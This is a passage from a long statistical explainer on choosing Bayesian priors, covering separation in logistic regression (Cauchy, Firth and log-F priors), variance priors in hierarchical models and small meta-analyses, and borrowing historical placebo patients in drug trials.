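Gelman later moved towards the critics' view. In a 2014 blog post, he called the recommended Cauchy prior "too weak in general" and described a gradual shift to stronger priors in applied work. The shift came partly because the epidemiologist Sander Greenland had argued that prior information about some quantities can be much stronger than the information in the data.

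### Firth's penalty and the log-F prior

An older remedy for separation began as a correction for bias. In 1993 David Firth showed that adding a penalty to the log likelihood removes most of the small-sample bias in maximum likelihood estimates:

penalised log likelihood = log likelihood + ½ ln |I(β)|

I(β) is the Fisher information for all the coefficients, and the bars denote its determinant. The penalty is equivalent to using Jeffreys's prior. With a single probability p and n trials, the information is n × p(1 − p), and half its logarithm is ln √(p(1 − p)) plus a constant. This has the same effect as adding the imaginary trial with half a success and half a failure, so Firth's method also gives ln 11 for five successes in five trials.

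With several factors the two approaches differ, because the determinant combines all the factors. Rahman and Sultana (2017), in *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction*, summarise Greenland and Mohammad Ali Mansournia's objections that the prior depends on the observed factors and their correlations, changes when the analyst adds or removes a factor, and is hard to translate into a range of odds ratios. Gelman rejects it as a general default because it changes with the choice of factors.

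Firth's method can also move an estimate further from no effect, even though its prior seems to favour no effect. Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, reanalysed a study of 2,992 births, 17 of which ended in the baby's death. Ten of the mothers had hydramnios, an excess of fluid around the baby, and one of their babies died. Had that baby survived, the data would have been separated. The odds ratio is (1/9) / (16/2,966), or 20.6. In this simple comparison, Firth's method is equivalent to adding half a case to each of the four counts, which gives (1.5/9.5) / (16.5/2,966.5), or 28.4. The estimate rises because the extra half death increases the deaths in the hydramnios group by 50% but those in the other group by only 3%.

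Greenland and Mansournia proposed to put the imaginary trials on the coefficient itself. Their log-F(m, m) prior adds this to the log likelihood for each coefficient β:

mβ/2 − m ln(1 + e^β)

For m = 1, the log-F(m,m) penalty is the logarithm of e^(β/2) / (1 + e^β), so the prior counts as one trial, half success and half failure. For m = 2, it counts as one success and one failure. An analyst can apply the prior by adding a few made-up records to the data and fitting the model with any logistic regression program. For hydramnios, log-F(1,1) lowers the estimated odds ratio from 20.6 to 11.2, and log-F(2,2) lowers it to 5.6. After adjustment for seven other factors, the estimates are 50.9 for maximum likelihood, 61.8 for Firth, 21.9 for log-F(1,1) and 7.8 for log-F(2,2). The true odds ratio is unknown, so we can't tell which estimate is closest.

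Gosho and colleagues therefore simulated data resembling the births study, with true odds ratios they had chosen. The table shows the average estimates.

| True odds ratio | Maximum likelihood | Firth | Log-F(1,1) | Log-F(2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 32 | 12 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 31 | 37 | 14 | 6.4 |
| 16 | 44 | 49 | 21 | 9.3 |

Firth's method performs worst, but the comparison is harsh because the averages cover only simulated data sets in which maximum likelihood gave an estimate. This excludes the sets in which none of the few exposed babies died, and the remaining sets tend to exaggerate the risk whichever method the analyst uses. The table still shows that no fixed prior is best throughout. Log-F(2,2) is closest when the true odds ratio is 1 or 4, and log-F(1,1) is closest when it is 16.

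Rahman and Sultana compared the methods on predicted risks instead of odds ratios. Firth's method and the log-F priors improved on maximum likelihood by similar amounts, but Firth's method biased the average predicted risk more than maximum likelihood did. Log-F(1,1) performed best overall.

That bias arises because Firth's penalty also acts on the intercept. Greenland and Mansournia leave the intercept without a prior, so the average predicted risk equals the observed rate. Gelman agrees that an intercept may reasonably be extreme, but he is reluctant to omit its prior, because a subset of the data may contain only successes, which would make the estimate degenerate again.

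Boonstra and colleagues argue for a tighter prior on the intercept. Under separation, the intercept and the coefficients can grow together, so allowing an extreme intercept also allows extreme coefficients. A very wide prior on the intercept also favors extreme risks. The Cauchy prior with scale 10 puts 62% of its probability on the risk for an average case being below 1 in 1,000 or above 999 in 1,000. Boonstra and colleagues instead set the prior's width from the sample size. With 100 cases, their rule puts 99% of the probability on risks between 0.5% and 99.5%, because a sample that small could hardly distinguish a more extreme risk from 0 or 1. In their simulations, this prior made the coefficient estimates more precise when the data were nearly separated and did no harm otherwise.

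### Infinite posterior means

All the estimates so far are peaks of the posterior, but many analysts report the posterior mean instead. Ghosh, Li and Mitra (2015) proved in *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* that this mean may not exist under independent Cauchy priors.

With five successes in five trials, the likelihood levels off at 1 as θ grows, so for large θ the posterior has the same shape as the prior. The Cauchy density falls in proportion to 1/θ², which is too slow for the posterior mean to be finite. The posterior peaks at 2.4, but its median is about 4.8, which corresponds to odds of more than 100 to 1. With a normal prior of the same scale, the peak is 2.5, the median is 2.8 and the mean is finite. The choice between these priors therefore has little effect on the peak but a large effect on the rest of the posterior.

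Ghosh and colleagues show that a coefficient's posterior mean doesn't exist exactly when its factor is a "solitary separator", meaning that it separates the cases without help from any other factor or the intercept. Centring the inputs can therefore change whether the mean exists. In their example, 50 people have a factor and all answer yes, while the 50 without it split evenly. If the factor is coded 0 and 1, its coefficient can grow without affecting the second group, and the mean doesn't exist. If it is coded −½ and ½, a larger coefficient lowers the second group's logit unless the intercept grows too. The prior makes it much less likely that both are extreme, so the mean exists.

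The estimated coefficient can still be implausibly large. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a model to 80 heart scans with 22 yes-or-no features and used it to predict cardiologists' diagnoses for another 187 scans. They used three priors, each with a scale of 2.5, and centred the inputs.

| Prior | Posterior mean of one coefficient involved in the separation | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 10.02 | 27.3% |
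| t, seven degrees of freedom | 3.24 | 25.7% |
| Normal | 2.73 | 25.1% |

The gap in wrong predictions is only about four patients, so it is weak evidence for any prior. The coefficients are a better reason to choose the normal prior, since the Cauchy default was supposed to make a shift of 10 unlikely. On a second data set without separation, the choice of prior made practically no difference. Ghosh and colleagues recommend normal priors for a full Bayesian analysis of separated data, and accept the Cauchy default for analysts who want only the peak of the posterior.

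In a 2015 blog post on this result, *Cauchy priors for logistic regression coefficients*, Gelman no longer recommended the Cauchy as a first choice. He suggested that a normal(0, 1) prior often makes sense in applications where nobody expects huge coefficients.

### Whether a finite estimate hides the problem

Critics could object that a prior that always gives a finite estimate hides the fact that the data can't determine the effect, whereas maximum likelihood at least produces a warning or an absurd standard error. Gelman and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that anyone can also run maximum likelihood and see that it fails, and that separation is itself information, which analysts lose if they drop the factor and can hardly use if they keep an infinite coefficient.

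Both replies are reasonable, but they don't settle how far to trust the estimate. Separated data set a lower limit on the effect. Five successes in five trials would happen less than 5% of the time if the coefficient were below 0.2, and for 50 successes in 50 trials that threshold rises to 2.8. The data set no upper limit, so the prior alone determines how far above that level the estimate lies. The table gives the peak of the posterior under six priors, along with the largest odds ratio in each prior's central 95% range.

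| Prior on the coefficient | Largest odds ratio in the 95% range | Chance of a coefficient beyond ±5 | Estimate, 5 in 5 | Estimate, 50 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, scale 2.5 | 62 trillion | 30% | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Cauchy, scale 0.75 | 14,000 | 9% | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Log-F(1,1) | 648 | 10% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Normal(0, 2.5) | 134 | 5% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Log-F(2,2) | 39 | 1% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Normal(0, 1) | 7 | under 0.0001% | 1.2 | 2.8 |

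Every prior in the table is proper and rules out an infinite effect. But the implied odds range from about 3 to 1 up to 12 to 1 for five successes in five trials, and more data don't bring them closer together. For 50 successes in 50 trials, they range from about 17 to 1 up to 156 to 1. An analyst with separated data should therefore report the direction of the effect with some confidence, but report its size only together with the prior.

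The last row also shows a risk in Gelman's later advice. After 50 successes in 50 trials, the normal(0, 1) prior gives a coefficient of 2.8 and a success rate of 94%. A true rate of 94% would produce 50 straight successes only about one time in twenty. The prior suits fields where large effects don't occur, but in the 1964 election it would have understated a real and very large divide.

A related criticism is that rescaling makes the prior depend on the data. If the toxin researchers had spread their doses twice as widely, one rescaled unit would have covered twice as much toxin. The same Cauchy prior would have allowed only half as large an effect per unit of dose, although the toxin was the same. Gelman and colleagues accept this drawback in order to have an automatic prior. They think it could cause difficulties when samples are very small, which is also when the prior matters most.

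### Current software defaults

The Cauchy default has spread beyond bayesglm, the R function that Gelman and colleagues wrote for it. *stdPriors*, a page in the documentation of another R package, describes the same scales of 10 and 2.5. Stata added Cauchy priors as an option in its July 2017 update, as described in *Bayesian logistic regression with Cauchy priors using the bayes prefix* (2017). Firth's penalty remains common in medicine. For example, *Aggregation-Sensitive Mortality Associations and Firth Penalized Logistic Regression After Hip Fracture Surgery* (2026) uses it to analyze deaths within 30 days of an operation.

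The R package rstanarm, which fits regressions using Stan, has switched to a default prior with lighter tails. It gives each coefficient a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5, which it then rescales automatically.

The rescaling makes this default weaker than it looks for rare factors. The package divides 2.5 by the standard deviation of the input, while the 2008 recipe left yes-or-no inputs on their original scale. A factor present in 10% of cases has a standard deviation of 0.3, so its prior widens to normal(0, 8.3). Five successes in five trials would then give a coefficient of 4.4 instead of 2.5, raising the odds from about 12:1 to about 80:1. Rare factors are also the most likely to separate the cases, so analysts should check the scale the software used.

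## Measuring differences between groups when there are few groups

In the examples so far, the analyst has had to supply the prior's centre and width. When the data come from several similar groups, such as schools or clinical trials, the groups themselves can supply both. A model that does this is called a hierarchical model. It has two levels:

measured effect y of a group ~ normal(θ, σ)

true effect θ of a group ~ normal(μ, τ)

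Here σ is the standard error of the group's measurement, and the analyst treats it as known. The true effects vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ, the spread between groups.

For any single group, the second line acts as a prior. By the earlier formula, it carries as much information as σ² / τ² measurements like the group's own. A small τ pulls each group's estimate strongly towards the common mean, while a large τ leaves it close to the group's own measurement. The analyst also has to estimate τ, and the precision of that estimate depends mainly on the number of groups. With eight groups, there are only eight values of θ to estimate it from, each measured with noise, however many people each group contains.

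### Eight coaching programmes

The standard example comes from a 1981 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Eight schools ran randomised experiments on short coaching programmes for the SAT, a US college admission test scored from 200 to 800. According to the bayesmeta documentation page *Rubin1981*, every school thought its programme was very successful, and nobody had a prior reason to think any programme was better than another. The first three columns below show the data from greta's *Eight schools*, in test points, with the schools labelled by letter. The remaining columns show the estimated effect for three possible values of τ.

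| School | Measured effect | Standard error | Estimate if τ = 0 | Estimate if τ = 5 | Estimate if τ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 21.0 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 16.1 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

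The estimated effect of school A's coaching is about 10 points if τ is 5 and about 21 if τ is 20. The common mean gets nine times the weight of school A's own result in the first case and about half the weight in the second.

### A spread of exactly zero

The measured effects have a standard deviation of 10.4 points, slightly less than the roughly 12.9 that measurement error alone would typically produce if all eight programmes were equally good. The maximum likelihood estimate of τ is zero.

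Taken literally, this means that all the programmes add exactly 7.7 points, including the one with a measured effect of 28 and the one with a measured effect of −1. It is a degenerate estimate, like an estimated death rate of zero after ten operations. The data don't favour zero by much. After averaging over μ, a spread of 5 points has 80% of the likelihood of a spread of zero, and 10 points has 40%. The likelihood becomes small only at around 20 points, where it is 5% of its value at zero.

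Such zeros are common. When all groups have the same standard error σ, restricted maximum likelihood, which accounts for μ also being estimated, returns zero whenever the variance of the measured effects is below σ². The table gives the probability of this when the true effects differ between groups.

| Number of groups | True spread half the standard error | Equal to it | Twice the standard error |
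|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 52% | 35% |
| 3 | 55% | 39% | 18% |
| 5 | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| 8 | 41% | 16% | 1% |

Estimating τ as zero also makes the common mean look too certain. For the eight schools, the mean's standard error is 4.1 points if τ is 0 and 5.5 if τ is 10.

### An infinite spread

A flat prior on τ errs in the other direction, by giving too much weight to large values. When τ is much larger than the standard errors, each measured effect contributes a factor of about 1/τ to the likelihood, and integrating over μ cancels one of these factors. With J groups, the likelihood therefore falls in proportion to 1/τ^(J − 1). The area under this curve is finite for three groups, but it is infinite for two, where the likelihood falls as 1/τ, and for one, where it doesn't fall at all, so a flat prior gives no valid posterior with fewer than three groups.

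With one or two groups, the flat prior gives an improper posterior, with all of its mass at infinitely large spreads. If we use only schools A and B and cap the flat prior at a spread of 100 points, the posterior median of τ is 30. With a cap of 1,000 it is about 100, and with 10,000 it is about 325. As the cap rises, the estimated spread grows without limit and pooling disappears.

Gelman finds the lack of pooling partly reasonable, since two groups provide little information about how much to pool. It also agrees with Charles Stein's classical result that, with fewer than three groups, no method beats the raw measurements for every possible set of true effects. But Gelman finds it awkward that the flat prior rules out pooling whatever the data, even when two schools have identical results.

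A flat prior on the variance τ² is worse, because it needs at least four groups to give a proper posterior. Even when the posterior is proper, flat priors tend to overestimate the spread. Suppose the true spreads are distributed evenly between 0 and some limit. An analyst who uses that limit will be right on average, but one who drops it will average in larger values that never occur, so the estimates will be too high.

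### Why the scale-invariant prior fails

The prior proportional to 1/σ worked well for two readings from an undocumented scale. Two different readings are impossible if the scale has no error, so the likelihood falls to zero as σ does, which cancels the prior's infinite mass near σ = 0.

But the same prior on τ, proportional to 1/τ, gives an improper posterior. Even if two schools have the same true effect, their estimated effects will differ because of measurement error. The likelihood at τ = 0 is therefore always positive, and for the eight schools it is highest there. Since the prior has infinite mass near zero and the likelihood there is positive, the posterior also has infinite mass near zero, and all of its mass lies at τ = 0.

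More data don't help, because even with a thousand schools whose results differ enormously, the likelihood at zero spread would be extremely small but still positive. Cutting the prior off at some tiny spread gives a proper posterior, but that posterior depends strongly on the cutoff.

### A prior worth two thousandths of a group

Many analysts avoided the improper posterior by using an inverse-gamma prior on τ², which resembles the scale-invariant prior but is proper. It was mathematically convenient because, if the true effects were known, the posterior for τ² would also be inverse-gamma. The manual for BUGS, an early program for Bayesian computation, used inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) in its examples, and this prior became a common default.

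Brehm, Wagner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* that an inverse-gamma(a, b) prior adds 2a imaginary groups to the real ones. The BUGS prior therefore adds only 0.002 of a group, yet it largely determines the answer for the eight schools, as the table shows.

| Prior | Posterior chance that τ is below 1 point | Estimate for school A |
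|---|---|---|
| Flat on τ | 10% | 11.4 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.01, 0.01) on τ² | 50% | 8.6 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 60% | 8.5 |
| Inverse-gamma with both settings at one billionth | 83% | 8.0 |

Making the prior "vaguer" strengthens its influence because it moves the prior closer to the scale-invariant prior, which has infinite mass near zero. The results do not stabilize as the prior's parameters are made smaller.

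The count of 0.002 is misleading because the prior puts about 98% of its probability on spreads above 100 points, which the data rule out. The analysis then depends on the remaining 2%, particularly on how the prior divides it among spreads that data from eight schools can't distinguish. More than half of the probability below 20 points lies below a single point.

Gelman also tried inverse-gamma(1, 1), which puts 94% of its probability on spreads between 0.5 and 5 points. The posterior closely followed the prior because the likelihood is nearly flat over that range. This prior carries as much information as two groups of data, and nothing about SAT coaching suggests a spread in that range.

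Polson and Scott (2011), in *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter*, object that an inverse-gamma density falls to zero at τ = 0, so it pushes the estimate away from zero, where pooling would help most. This is compatible with the opposite-sounding criticism above because the prior's effect depends on the unit of measurement. The BUGS prior peaks at a spread of about 0.04, which is practically zero on a test scored in hundreds of points. In a problem where real spreads are around 0.01, the same prior would nearly rule out the true value.

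### The half-Cauchy on three schools

For eight schools, Gelman considered a flat prior on the between-school spread τ good enough. The posterior median of τ is 5.2 points, and there is only a 2.5% chance that τ exceeds 21. Gelman then kept only schools A, B and C. Three is the smallest number of schools for which the flat prior gives a proper posterior, and that posterior has a very long upper tail.

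Gelman's remedy was a half-Cauchy prior, which is the positive half of a Cauchy distribution centred at zero:

density ∝ 1 / (1 + (τ / A)²)

The prior density is nearly flat for spreads well below the scale A, then falls gradually. Gelman thought the spread between coaching programmes was very unlikely to exceed 100 points, and set A to 25, a little above the spread he thought likely.

In Gelman's histograms, this prior removes most of the implausible upper tail and leaves the lower end shaped mostly by the likelihood. The table shows the size of the change, calculated by integrating the posterior numerically. It also includes two half-normal priors, the positive halves of normal distributions centred at zero.

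| Prior on τ, schools A to C | Posterior median | Chance that τ exceeds 50 | Chance that τ exceeds 100 | 97.5% of the posterior lies below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 23 | 27% | 14% | 571 |
| Half-normal, scale 100 | 18 | 16% | 4% | 112 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 25 | 11 | 4% | 0.5% | 58 |
| Half-normal, scale 25 | 11 | 1% | under 0.001% | 42 |

Under the flat prior, the 95% interval for the spread between schools extends to 571 points, although the test's scores span only 600. The half-Cauchy prior cuts that limit by a factor of ten and halves the median, from 23 to 11. Data from three schools are too few to show which value is closer to the true spread, so the estimate depends on the prior.

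Gelman recommended starting with a flat prior on τ when there are at least five groups, and using a half-Cauchy or another half-t distribution when there are fewer. Half-t priors are as easy to compute with as the inverse-gamma, because τ can then be written as the product of two simpler quantities that software updates in turn.

When a model has several spreads, the data can also help set the scale A. Gelman's example is an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, some with only one or four degrees of freedom. With flat priors, the analysis couldn't rule out extremely large values for several of the nine spreads. Gelman then modeled the spreads hierarchically, giving them a common half-Cauchy prior and estimating its scale from the data at 1.8, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 5.1. The medians of the spreads mostly stayed the same, but the upper ends of their intervals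 fell sharply.

Polson and Scott supported the half-Cauchy by measuring the average squared error of the estimated group effects, a criterion that both Bayesian and frequentist statisticians can accept. The half-Cauchy did about as well as the James–Stein estimator, a classical pooling method that always has lower expected error than the raw measurements when there are at least three groups. In an example with ten groups, whose true effects varied about as much as the measurement error, the expected total squared error was 8.6, compared with 10 for the raw measurements. They recommended the half-Cauchy as a default to replace the inverse-gamma, but conceded that there was no conclusive reason to choose it over similar priors.

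### Moving the estimate one standard error from zero

Many researchers use software that returns a single estimate of τ, the standard deviation between groups, instead of a posterior. With few groups, that estimate is often zero. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) proposes a small correction, which is to add log τ to the log likelihood before maximizing it. Because log τ falls to minus infinity as τ approaches zero, the estimate can't be zero.

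The correction is easy to work out when the maximum likelihood estimate is zero. Near its peak, a log likelihood looks like a parabola, −τ² / (2s²), where s is the standard error of the estimate. The software then maximises

log τ − τ² / (2s²)

The slope of this is 1/τ − τ/s², which is zero when τ = s. The estimate therefore moves one standard error away from zero. The log likelihood there is only ½ below its maximum, so the new estimate fits the data almost as well as the maximum likelihood estimate.

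If the maximum likelihood estimate is some positive value t, the same steps give

τ = ( t + √(t² + 4s²) ) / 2

An estimate of one standard error rises to 1.6 standard errors, while an estimate of ten standard errors rises only to 10.1. The correction is never larger than the standard error s, and it shrinks as more groups make s smaller.

For the eight schools, after averaging over μ, the corrected estimate of the spread is about 7 points. This gives an estimate of about 12 points for school A, compared with 7.7 if the spread were zero. Chung and colleagues describe their estimate of the spread as a good approximation to the posterior median under a noninformative prior. Here it is somewhat high, since the median under the flat prior is 5.2. It will typically be high when the peak is at zero, because the flat-prior posterior is then roughly half of a normal curve, whose median is 0.67s.

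Chung and colleagues also found that their default estimated the model's parameters and their standard errors better than maximum likelihood or restricted maximum likelihood did. The standard errors improve for the reason seen in the eight schools example, where setting τ to zero understates the uncertainty in the common mean.

Adding log τ is the same as using a prior with density proportional to τ, which is a flat prior on the variance. Gelman advised against that prior in 2006 because it overestimates the spread and needs at least four groups. That advice doesn't conflict with the correction, because Gelman was considering the whole posterior and the correction uses only its peak. A long upper tail moves a posterior's mean and median but not its peak. Chung and colleagues define the correction as the limit of a family of gamma priors, log-gamma(2, λ), as λ goes to zero. A researcher who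 knows something about the spread can choose a larger λ.

### Meta-analyses of two or three trials

Medical researchers meet this problem most often in meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. The studies are the groups, and τ measures how much the true effect varies between them, for example because their patients differ. The analyst is usually more interested in the common mean μ than in the effect in any one study.

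Suppose two trials of a drug find odds ratios of 0.45 and 0.82 for a bad outcome, which are −0.8 and −0.2 on the log scale, each with a standard error of 0.3. The midpoint on the log scale corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.61. The table shows the 95% interval for the common effect under several ways of handling τ, with a flat prior on μ.

| Treatment of τ | Half-width on the log scale | Interval for the odds ratio |
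|---|---|---|
| Both trials have the same true effect (τ = 0) | 0.42 | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.28 to 1.3 |
| Half-normal prior, scale 1 | 1.27 | 0.17 to 2.2 |
| Spread judged only from the gap between the two trials | 3.81 | 0.013 to 27 |
| Flat prior on τ | no interval | no interval |

The first row uses maximum likelihood and makes the drug look clearly effective. The fourth row uses the same multiplier of 12.706 as the example of the letter weighed twice, and its interval is too wide to be useful to a doctor. The half-normal priors give intervals in between because they include a rough idea of how much trials differ. If τ were 0.5, about 95% of trials would have odds ratios within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one, and if τ were 1, the factor would be 7.

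The choice between those two priors changes the interval a great deal, and the trials provide too little information to choose between them. Under the prior with scale 0.5, the median of τ is 0.34 before the trials and 0.32 after them. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) warn in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* that a posterior may largely repeat the prior in this way when studies are few. They looked at meta-analyses of two to five studies and mainly conclude that analysts should state and justify the prior openly, if possible before they see the results. Fixing the prior in advance avoids the suspicion that analysts adjusted it to suit their conclusion.

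Röver and colleagues favour priors whose density is roughly level near zero and declines from there, such as the half-normal, half-t or half-Cauchy. The flat prior needs at least three studies, and even then they consider it overly conservative. They also discourage inverse-gamma priors because studies with different results may still share a single true effect, which is also why the scale-invariant prior fails.

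They suggest that a spread that is too large does less harm than one that is too small, because it leads to a wider interval and less pooling. They add the condition "within reasonable limits", and the fourth row of the table shows why. An interval from 0.013 to 27 would not be wrong, but it would be too wide to distinguish a drug that halves the risk from one that does nothing.

A classical 95% interval is designed to have 95% coverage whatever the value of τ, but a Bayesian interval with a proper prior achieves it only on average over the values of τ that the prior describes. The Bayesian interval contains the true value more than 95% of the time when studies are unusually alike and less than 95% of the time when they are unusually different. An analyst who picks a prior with too small a scale will therefore be overconfident when the studies disagree.

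Past meta-analyses can help in choosing the scale because they show how much studies of similar treatments have differed. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) is about turning this evidence into priors. The next section applies a related idea to data on patients from earlier trials, using priors that can lose influence if the new data disagree with them.

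### From half-Cauchy to half-normal

The half-Cauchy has since become less popular, for much the same reason as the Cauchy prior for regression coefficients. With a scale of 25 points, it still puts 16% of its probability on spreads above 100 points and 5% on spreads above 300, which are impossible for coaching programmes. The heavy tail also slows or disrupts the software that samples from the posterior.

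In a 2018 blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman described a progression from flat priors through half-Cauchy and half-t priors to a half-normal with a scale of 1. Another post, *3 new priors you can’t do without, for coefficients and variance parameters*, describes rescaling the data so that a difference of 1 would be large, then giving every spread a half-normal(0, 1) prior. Gelman presents this as a starting point and adds that a colleague would probably prefer a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, and might be right.

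Two analysts can both follow the advice and get different posteriors, depending on how they rescale the data. An analyst who treats 25 points as a large difference between coaching programmes gets the prior in the last row of the three-schools table, with a posterior median of 11. One who divides by the standard deviation of SAT scores, which is about 100 points, gets the prior in the second row, with a posterior median of 18 and a 97.5% limit almost three times as high.

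Counting a prior as a number of imaginary groups is a limited way to measure its strength, because the count ignores the prior's scale. Brehm and colleagues take this number to be the degrees of freedom of a half-t prior, so a half-Cauchy counts as one group. A half-normal is a half-t with infinite degrees of freedom, so it counts as infinitely many groups. Yet a half-normal with a scale of 100 restrains the estimates for the three schools less than a half-Cauchy with a scale of 25.

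Brehm and colleagues compared half-t and inverse-gamma priors by simulation, using three models, one based on the eight schools. They tested 14 priors on 100 simulated data sets for each setting. In most settings, the half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the spread. Intervals from the inverse-gamma priors contained the true spread about as often and were shorter. When the true spread was very small, the sampling software had trouble, especially with the half-t priors.

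The inverse-gamma prior did better here than in Gelman's example, but the test was also easier. Eleven of the 14 priors had a scale equal to the true spread or within a factor of 1.5 of it, and nobody analysing real data knows the true spread. With 100 data sets, an estimated coverage of 95% also has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between priors mean little.

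Software that explores the whole posterior doesn't need the correction for a zero estimate, because it averages over all plausible spreads, but it can run slowly when much of the posterior lies near zero. In his 2018 post, Gelman suggested that a prior that firmly excludes spreads near zero might fix this, and guessed that in most problems analysts know enough about the scale to choose one. The weak log τ correction isn't strong enough, because it allows spreads arbitrarily close to zero. For the eight schools, a prior that excluded spreads near zero would discard the values that fit the data best.

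## Borrowing from earlier patients in a drug trial

Most of the priors so far were deliberately weak, but drug companies sometimes have good reason to use a strong one. When a company tests a new drug against a placebo, earlier trials may already have given the same placebo to hundreds of similar patients. If those patients can stand in for part of the new placebo group, the trial can be smaller and quicker. The gain is largest where patients are scarce, and the FDA says Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and children's medicines.

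The new patients may differ from the old ones, perhaps because standard care has improved. A prior that counts as much as a hundred patients can then outweigh the data from the new trial.

### 513 old patients who count as 43

*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a Novartis trial of the drug secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. The trial gave the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only six. Eight earlier trials supplied data on another 513 placebo patients, of whom 127 (25%) had responded.

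The company couldn't simply add the 513 earlier placebo patients to its own six, because response rates in the old placebo groups ran from 12% to 37%. That is a wider spread than chance usually produces, so the true rate seems to vary between trials. The hierarchical model of the previous section allows for this variation, and its prediction for a ninth trial becomes the prior for the new placebo group. Statisticians call this a meta-analytic-predictive prior. Its 95% range is 11% to 47%. If all 513 patients had come from one population, the range would have been about 21% to 29%.

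The trial used a Beta(11, 32) prior for the placebo response rate, which carries as much information as 43 patients. Of the 24 patients on the drug, 15 responded, as did one of the six on placebo. With a flat prior for the drug's response rate, the probability that the drug works better than placebo is 99.9% under the Beta(11, 32) prior and 97.3% if the placebo rate also gets a flat prior. Both are above the 95% required for success.

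### Adding a weak part to a strong prior

Weber and colleagues advise adding a weak component to any prior built from earlier patients, in case those patients turn out to be irrelevant. For example, if 30 of 100 earlier patients responded, the analyst might give 90% of the weight to a Beta(30, 70) prior and 10% to the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, which carries as much information as two patients. The analyst can read the 10% as the probability that the earlier patients don't help predict how the new ones will respond.

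Each part then updates as usual. After s responses in 20 new patients, the strong part becomes Beta(30 + s, 90 − s) and the weak part Beta(1 + s, 21 − s). Bayes' theorem also updates the two weights:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability the part gave to the observed result

Suppose 6 of the 20 respond. Beta(30, 70) gives this result a probability of 17.5%, while the flat prior gives every count from 0 to 20 a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. Multiplying these by the prior weights, 0.90 and 0.10, gives 0.157 for the strong part and 0.005 for the weak one, so the strong part's share rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

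If 15 of the 20 patients respond, the probability of that result is still 4.8% under the flat prior but only 0.015% under the strong prior, about 300 times lower. The strong part's share of the mixture then falls to 0.03.

| Responses in 20 | Observed rate | Estimate, strong prior alone | Strong part's weight afterwards | Estimate, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
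| 9 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.350 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

With 15 responses, the strong prior alone gives 45/120, or 0.375, half the rate in the new patients. The mixture gives 0.72.

In the row for 12 responses, the posterior has two peaks, one near 0.35 and one near 0.6, and the mean of 0.46 falls in the trough between them. Reporting only the mean would give a rate that neither part of the prior supports.

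The starting weight matters most in such cases. After 12 responses, the estimate is 0.56 if the strong part starts at 50%, 0.46 if it starts at 90%, and 0.37 if it starts at 99%. The FDA's draft guidance describes the choice of weight as the main difficulty with mixture priors. In *Mixture Data-Dependent Priors*, Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2017) propose computing the weight from the distance between the observed data and data simulated under the informative prior. They acknowledge the standard criticism that this uses the data twice. An ordinary mixture already lets the data update the weight through Bayes' theorem, so it is simpler to fix a starting weight in advance and show the results for several others.

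An older alternative, the power prior, counts each past patient as a fixed fraction of a new one. If that fraction is one fifth, 30 responses in 100 past patients count as 6 in 20. The estimate after 15 responses in the new trial is then 21/40, or 0.525. The estimate remains a compromise however much the two records disagree. The FDA calls using a fixed fraction "static discounting". It uses "dynamic discounting" for methods, such as the mixture prior, that borrow less when the data differ more.

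### Where the protection fails

A mixture prior can only adjust for a conflict that shows up in the new data, and a trial that borrows placebo patients enrolls few of its own. If three of six placebo patients respond, the observed rate is 50%, well above the 30% among earlier patients. But the strong part's weight rises from 0.90 to 0.92, because three responses in six patients is unremarkable when the true rate is 30%.

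Weber and colleagues calculated how often a trial that borrows placebo patients would declare a useless drug effective. In each row, the drug and the placebo have the same true response rate, and the robust prior gives its weak part a weight of 20%.

| True response rate in both groups | False successes, old patients only | False successes, with weak part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
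| 75% | 59.8% | 17.3% |

If half of all patients respond whatever they take, the old records pull the placebo estimate down towards 25%, and the useless drug looks about twice as good as the placebo. The weak part cuts false successes from 32% of trials to 19%, which is still high. The cases in the last two rows are unlikely, though, because the old trials imply only a 2.5% chance that the placebo rate is above about 48%. How much those rows matter depends on how far one trusts the old trials, and the weak part was supposed to allow for doubt about them.

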